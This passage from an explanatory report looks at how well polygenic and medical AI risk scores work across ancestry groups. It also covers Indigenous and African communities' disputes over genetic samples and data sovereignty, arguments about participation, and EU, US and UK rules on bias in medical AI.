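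Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues tested whether adding the polygenic score to a clinical risk score improved diabetes prediction in 17,920 people in All of Us, 2,074 of whom developed diabetes during follow-up. The clinical score used nine factors, including age, BMI, blood glucose and whether a parent had diabetes. They measured accuracy with the concordance index, which is similar to an AUC but measures how well a score predicts the order in which people become ill. Adding the polygenic score raised the index from 0.83 to 0.85 in Europeans and from 0.77 to 0.78 in Admixed Americans. In people of African ancestry, the clinical score alone reached 0.73, and they report no significant improvement from adding the polygenic score. That group had only 1,980 people, so the test could have missed a small benefit. Better genetic data would not fix the clinical score's much lower accuracy in this group.

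A modest average improvement can still matter for people with extreme scores. Among Europeans, people in the top 2.5% of scores had 6.25 times the odds of diabetes of those with middling scores. Among people of African ancestry, they had 3.43 times the odds. A score's usefulness also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that, among people with middling scores, diabetes affects 10% of Europeans and 15% of people of African ancestry. The risk in the top 2.5% would then be about 41% for Europeans and 38% for people of African ancestry. The people identified by the less accurate score would have almost the same risk and might benefit just as much from early treatment. Both figures would need checking for calibration, which Oselu and colleagues say researchers report less consistently than ranking.

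Diverse recruitment also doesn't remove some differences in accuracy within ancestry groups. *Polygenic risk score for type 2 diabetes shows context-dependent effects across populations* examined another multi-ancestry score in 244,637 people with diabetes and 637,891 without. The score worked better in people who were younger, male, not overweight and without high blood pressure. An accuracy figure for a whole ancestry group can therefore be wrong for many of its members, as with the blood pressure and schooling scores that Mostafavi and colleagues tested.

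For Alzheimer's disease, the score's practical value is less clear. *Scientists build a more accurate Alzheimer’s risk score using global DNA data* (Dolan, 2026) reports that such scores explain only a modest fraction of a person's total risk. Kurniansyah and colleagues found that people with high scores already had poorer memory at 60, but the score did not predict how fast patients declined after diagnosis. It might help researchers choose participants for a prevention trial, but it would be of very little use in predicting the course of the disease in a patient who already has it.

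## Participation, control of data and oversight: cases and arguments

Every score built from more diverse data depends on people who agree to give their blood, genomes and medical records. Some communities agreed, then later sued the researchers or demanded their samples back. They objected to how researchers had used the data and to who had decided on that use.

"Participation" can mean four things. People can give data, as members of the Million Veteran Program do. Researchers can consult people about a decision that someone else will make. For example, *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports opinion polls and group discussions about how the UK should regulate medical AI. Members of a community can help choose the problem and design the model, including the outcome it predicts. Or a community can control how others use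 its data, with the power to refuse a study or take samples back.

Patients who only contribute data make a dataset larger, but giving them a say in the design might do more to prevent faults like the one in the care-management score. That score used cost as a measure of illness, and patients who reviewed the plan could have objected.

### The Havasupai and Arizona State University

The Havasupai live in the Grand Canyon. In 1989 some of them asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing in the tribe, and he brought in the geneticist Therese Markow (*Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*). The tribal council approved a study of diabetes and genes in 1990 (Kabata 2024, *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*). But the consent form mentioned research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders",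 which covers far more than diabetes.

Accounts differ on how many people gave blood and whether they all signed a consent form. Kabata describes about 100 people in 1990 and 130 over the next few years, without proper written consent. In the other account, about 400 people gave blood and all signed the broad consent form.

The researchers found no genetic link to diabetes and, according to Kabata, never told the tribe. They and scientists elsewhere then used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. A tribal member, Carletta Tilousi, learned of these other studies at a dissertation presentation in 2003. An investigation traced 23 publications to the samples, only eight of them about diabetes. The Havasupai considered the inbreeding research demeaning, and the migration research contradicted their own account of their origins. They banned the university's employees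 from their land.

The tribe and 52 participants sued in 2004, seeking $60 million. In 2010 the university's governing board settled for $700,000, shared among 41 people. It also returned the remaining samples, agreed to work with the tribe on health and education, and formally apologised, as The State Press' *ABOR settles lawsuit with Havasupai tribe over blood samples* (2010) reports. Markow maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies, according to a New York Times article reproduced in Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010). Because of the settlement, no court decided whether the broad form covered those studies. *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* describes the policy on consulting tribes that the board adopted in 2018.

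A narrower consent form might not have been enough. In 1985 a researcher at the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth, an Indigenous people in Canada, who had signed consent forms for an arthritis study. The researcher later took the samples to Utah and then to Oxford, where other scientists used them to study viruses and population genetics. Kabata reports that the Nuu-chah-nulth found out in 2000 and had the samples returned to British Columbia in 2004. They then set up their own research ethics committee, and Canada's national health research agency wrote guidelines on research with Indigenous people.

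### African DNA at the Wellcome Sanger Institute

A similar dispute became public in 2019. Stellenbosch University in South Africa held DNA samples from indigenous groups in several countries, including South Africa and Botswana. It demanded that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, return the samples and stop any commercial use of them, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019).

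*When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*, by Malherbe and Harriman, traces how the samples reached Sanger. The participants had consented only to research. Stellenbosch sent the samples to an American university under a contract that forbade passing them on without written permission. They then went to a second American university and from there to Sanger, both times without Stellenbosch's approval. Malherbe, who works at Stellenbosch, and Harriman blame the first American university for not enforcing the contract when a researcher left. They add that a laboratory in the United States could easily overlook the restrictions, because South African law treats extracted DNA as human tissue and American law doesn't.

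They also say that the Wellcome Sanger Institute used the material commercially, which it denies. In *Sanger Institute refutes allegations of misuse of African DNA data*, the institute states that one employee proposed a commercial product, but that it did not pursue the idea and has earned nothing from the research. In 2018, a barrister found no wrongdoing but said the institute's procedures could be improved. Intellectual property lawyers later concluded that the institute had not broken any contract.

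Both accounts come from parties to the dispute. They conflict less than they seem to, because the contract that Malherbe and Harriman describe bound the American university. The samples could therefore have been transferred without permission even if Sanger broke none of its own agreements.

Stellenbosch took back custody of the material and opened discussions with the communities. It could not negotiate a share of any profits for them, because their consent ruled out commercial use. H3Africa, another African project, planned for commercial use from the start. It chose 350 samples for a genotyping array, a chip that reads selected variants, partly because the donors' consent did not prohibit commercial use.

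### All of Us and tribal nations

The All of Us Research Program recruits individuals, but federally recognised tribes in the United States are sovereign governments and claim authority over research on their citizens. The programme began formal consultations with them in 2019, after it had started enrolling people. According to its *2023 Tribal Consultation Report*, it committed in 2021 not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's permission, not to reveal participants' tribal affiliation without the tribe's agreement, and to include Native people in its governing bodies. It also gave participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native six months to withdraw before researchers could see their data.

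The programme planned to release those data after the withdrawal period, but in 2022 two tribal advisory committees asked it to wait until it had a suitable review process. It agreed, and consulted again in 2023. No elected tribal leaders attended the main meeting, and only one tribe and one inter-tribal organisation sent written comments. The programme then added Native members to its oversight boards and planned to release the data in late 2024. It has since published *Working with All of Us data*, guidance for researchers.

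The inter-tribal organisation USET SPF, which represents 33 tribal nations, objected that this was not enough. In its letter, USET SPF (2023) argued that research on a tribe's citizens can harm the whole tribe even when each participant has consented. It wanted current participants to stay in only if they opted in again. The programme had rejected this as too great a burden on individuals. USET SPF also asked for approval by tribal review boards, and for a task force of Native experts to examine all proposals to use the data. The programme instead offered to bring in Native advisers when someone flagged a proposal for review.

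Tribes gained a veto over recruitment on their land but not over the use of data from citizens who live elsewhere. All of Us first gave researchers access to its data in May 2020, but data on people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native were withheld until at least the end of 2023. During that time, researchers could not use the programme to check how well a model worked for these groups.

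### Indigenous data sovereignty

USET SPF's demands reflect the principle of Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous nations and peoples to govern how others collect, own and use their data. *Culturally Responsive Opioid and Other Drug Prevention for American Indian/Alaska Native People* describes a drug-prevention trial in which the Cherokee Nation exercises this right. The Nation's review board approved the trial's plan and must review every paper and presentation. Emory University, the Nation's partner in the trial, needs permission to see the data.

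The best-known statement of the principle is CARE, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The community should gain from the data, which individual consent from every participant doesn't ensure. It should also have a say in who uses its data and for what purpose. Researchers must show how their work supports the community, and its rights and wellbeing should be their main concern from collection to reuse.

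CARE can conflict with open science, which encourages researchers to make data as easy to reuse as possible. Mascalzoni, Niedbalski and colleagues (2026), in *A call to action for an equitable global genomic system*, suggest federated access as a compromise. Each institution or community keeps its data on its own computers, runs approved analyses there and sends out only the results. This suits polygenic scores, since programs like PRS-CSx need only summary results from each population. But the tribal authority that *Partnership for Native American Cancer Prevention* describes also covers aggregate data, so a community could still refuse to release the summaries.

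Community control also requires someone with authority to speak for the community. In 2009 researchers sequenced DNA from four elderly San people in Namibia, who gave consent on video. San organisations complained that nobody had asked for their approval. But later research in South Africa, which Kabata cites, found that San people there made such decisions without consulting the San Council. In 2017 San leaders published a code of research ethics that requires community approval, but the council represents only the San of South Africa, and many San live in other countries.

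When scientists collect data on Native people in US cities, away from tribal land, it is similarly unclear who should approve the research, according to *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection*, a report on a three-day meeting of 36 specialists. Some people who identify as American Indian are not citizens of any tribe, so no tribal government can approve the use of their data on their behalf.

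### The case for inclusion

The argument for recruiting more people is strongest where a shortage of data caused the error, because consultation could not have supplied the missing data. A few dozen more Black volunteers in the comparison group could have prevented some of the heart-disease misdiagnoses, and a European study could not have found the East Asian variant that predicts drinking.

LoTempio argues that if public genome collections stay as small as they are now, companies with private data will build the leading models, and outsiders will not be able to examine what went into them. Fewer than 5,000 whole human genomes are available for anyone to download without restriction, while laboratories have sequenced tens of millions.

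Strict control of data can also slow research that would help the people it protects. In comments carried by NEPAD, the African Union's development agency, the Nigerian-born geneticist Rotimi warned that African scientists risked becoming too protective of their data. Rotimi attributed most of genomics' success to international sharing and asked whether restrictions were protecting communities or "protecting ethicists and scientists".

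### Data without benefit

Critics reply that the benefits of sharing often go to people other than those who contributed. Stellenbosch University describes a decades-long flow of samples from Africa to richer countries, often without valid consent or any transfer agreement. During the West African Ebola outbreak of 2014 to 2016, thousands of specimens left the continent without consent. The complaint also applies to knowledge. UC Davis recounts that companies patented the San's use of the hoodia cactus to suppress hunger and hoped to sell an obesity drug, at first without involving the San.

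Supporters of inclusion can answer that this is a reason to include people on better terms rather than exclude them. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, a group of researchers based in Africa published guidelines in 2018 against "helicopter" research, in which foreign scientists collect samples and go home. The group wanted a larger role for African scientists and health benefits for African citizens. H3Africa required African researchers to lead its projects.

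Good terms in an agreement help only if someone can enforce them. In Mascalzoni and colleagues' comparison of genomic programmes, H3Africa has strong rules on community engagement but no binding enforcement and only partial benefit-sharing. The contract covering the Stellenbosch samples prohibited what was later done with them. An agreement also needs a way to track samples and someone with the money and authority to act on a breach.

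### Categories that recruitment can harden

Recruiting by race can make racial groups seem more biologically distinct than they are, which is part of LoTempio's objection to sampling from pre-named populations. An All of Us genetics chart drew criticism for how it depicted race (Center for Genetics and Society, *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*). Work on fairness can add to the problem, since most methods for equalising accuracy require every patient to be assigned to a group. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk (2024), in *Revisiting Technical Bias Mitigation Strategies*, quote a description of the field as "an emerging race-making institution".

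LoTempio proposes sampling more densely, so that people of mixed or intermediate ancestry fill the gaps between genetic clusters and the clusters are no longer distinct. Similarly, Ding and colleagues' measure of genetic distance estimates a score's accuracy for each person without assigning anyone to a group. Researchers would still need racial categories to detect unequal treatment, but the categories do less harm there because they describe how society classifies people rather than how genomes differ.

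Dense sampling is harder to reconcile with community control. A tribe or council can approve research only on its own members, but a collection designed to blur the boundaries between groups would include many people whom no such body represents. One partial solution may be to treat tribal citizenship as a political status and not a race, as USET SPF does in its letter. Researchers could then respect a tribe's authority over its citizens without assuming that those citizens are genetically alike.

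### Better predictions and the same access to care

A more accurate model doesn't help people who can't get the treatment it recommends. Researchers found no genetic explanation for diabetes among the Havasupai, and even a successful genetic score would not have given them a clinic in the Grand Canyon, where they live. In interviews that Native-research specialists conducted for *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples*, many people questioned whether recruiting large numbers of Indigenous people into All of Us was a relevant or appropriate response to inequity. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk cite studies in which only about 22% of medical AI implementations had a direct effect on health.

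This objection is weaker when a tool is used to decide who gets care. Removing race from the kidney formula, and then correcting waiting times, moved thousands of Black patients up the transplant waiting list. With a corrected care-management score, more Black patients who are sick would get a nurse. In both cases a more accurate tool improves access directly, though only for people who already see a doctor. The objection is stronger for a genetic score for Alzheimer's disease, because doctors could do little with the result for most patients, however accurate the score became.

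### Participation in building medical AI

Several organisations now want patients to help govern medical AI as well as supply its data. In KFF's *AI in Health Care* (2026), the emergency physician Uché Blackstock argues that the communities a tool is meant to serve should help govern it, alongside regulators and review boards. *Building a Healthier Future* (2026), from the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, also includes community participation in its framework for health AI.

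One reason is that developers have to make choices that statistics can't settle. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk point out that patients may prefer models that ignore race, while doctors may find race clinically relevant. Ignoring race would have made Zink and colleagues' colorectal cancer model less accurate, but patients might still have good reasons to prefer that, such as distrust of how hospitals use race. Developers are also unlikely to share the background of many patients. In 2021, Black graduates earned 2.4% of new American doctorates in AI, and Hispanic graduates 3.2%.

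So far, this work has mostly changed procedures. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk describe one framework in which developers and the people affected repeatedly negotiate what a fair model should do, and another that helps doctors bring patients' values into decisions about using AI. The community cases led to ethics committees, codes, new board members and a delayed data release. These are real changes in who decides, but in none of them did anyone measure whether a model became more accurate or patients became healthier. A study could test this by building two models for the same task, one with a community's involvement and one without, and comparing their errors in each group. Without that evidence, the case for participation rests on people's right to influence decisions that affect them, and on the reasonable but untested idea that they will notice faults developers miss.

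Critics also doubt that much of what developers call participation is participation. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warn of "participation washing". They observe that much participation is work, often unpaid, such as labelling images or producing data, and that a single round of consultation can make a system look legitimate without changing it. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane and colleagues see real potential in participation but warn that companies can co-opt it, and ask who mainly benefits. In genomics, Mascalzoni and colleagues similarly say that engagement risks becoming "performative" unless communities can influence priorities and, where appropriate, refuse.

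The tribes' dealings with All of Us were more than nominal by that standard, because the programme stopped recruiting on tribal land and held back data it had planned to release. But the programme still made the final decision on everything else.

### Laws and oversight

Legal duties apply whether or not a developer is willing to listen, and the European Union's AI Act has the most direct rule on data. Developers of high-risk systems must train and test them on data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people they will be used on, and check the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. They must also state what their data are supposed to measure, which could matter more than representativeness for a fault like the care-management score's.

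These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses, such as police face recognition, and to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates. The Act also regulates how AI is used, for example by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems.

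A 2024 US federal rule under the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination applies to hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. From May 2025, they had to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty to identify tools would cover the old kidney formula because it had a race term, and the care-management score only because it used age and sex. It would not cover a chest X-ray model whose only input is the image, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model. Patients would also find it hard to win a claim. Djiberou Mahamadou and Trotsyuk quote legal commentary that proof of a biased algorithm is not enough without an actual injury.

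Runquist writes that these federal requirements are narrowing. A presidential order in April 2025 directed agencies to give low priority to cases about practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent. Most of the gaps in medical models arise from such practices. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping a rule that required sellers of medical-record software to disclose how they developed and tested their prediction tools. Runquist argues that the heads of health systems have the most direct influence over AI's effect on disparities, because they decide which tools to buy and keep. Runquist gives them a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race as an input.

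In Britain, the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body, published proposals in September 2026 after a discussion with health organisations in July. *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026) calls for early involvement of patients from diverse communities. The Observatory also wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory across AI, according to the headline of Bone (2026), *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*. A national commission that reported at about the same time recommended introducing new medical AI in stages, monitoring it continuously and giving the medicines regulator stronger powers, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026).

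| Measure | What it asks about data | What it asks about use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (postponed) | Representative data, checks for bias, a statement of what the data measure | Human oversight |
| US rule of 2024 | Nothing about training data | Find tools that use race and similar inputs, and reduce the risk of discrimination |
| Runquist's proposals | Openness from sellers about their tools | Audits before purchase, visible results for each group |
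| NHS Race and Health Observatory | No specific data standard in its public summary | Early involvement of communities, racial equity throughout NHS AI |
| UK commission | No specific data standard in the published summary | Introduction in stages, continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement |

Monitoring a tool in use can reveal a gap in performance between groups whatever the cause, including causes that a rule on training data would miss, such as a faulty sensor or a badly chosen cut-off. Monitoring works only if the hospital records patients' race or ethnicity and can check the tool against a sound measure of their health. A hospital that monitored only how well the care-management score predicted cost would have missed the score's fault.
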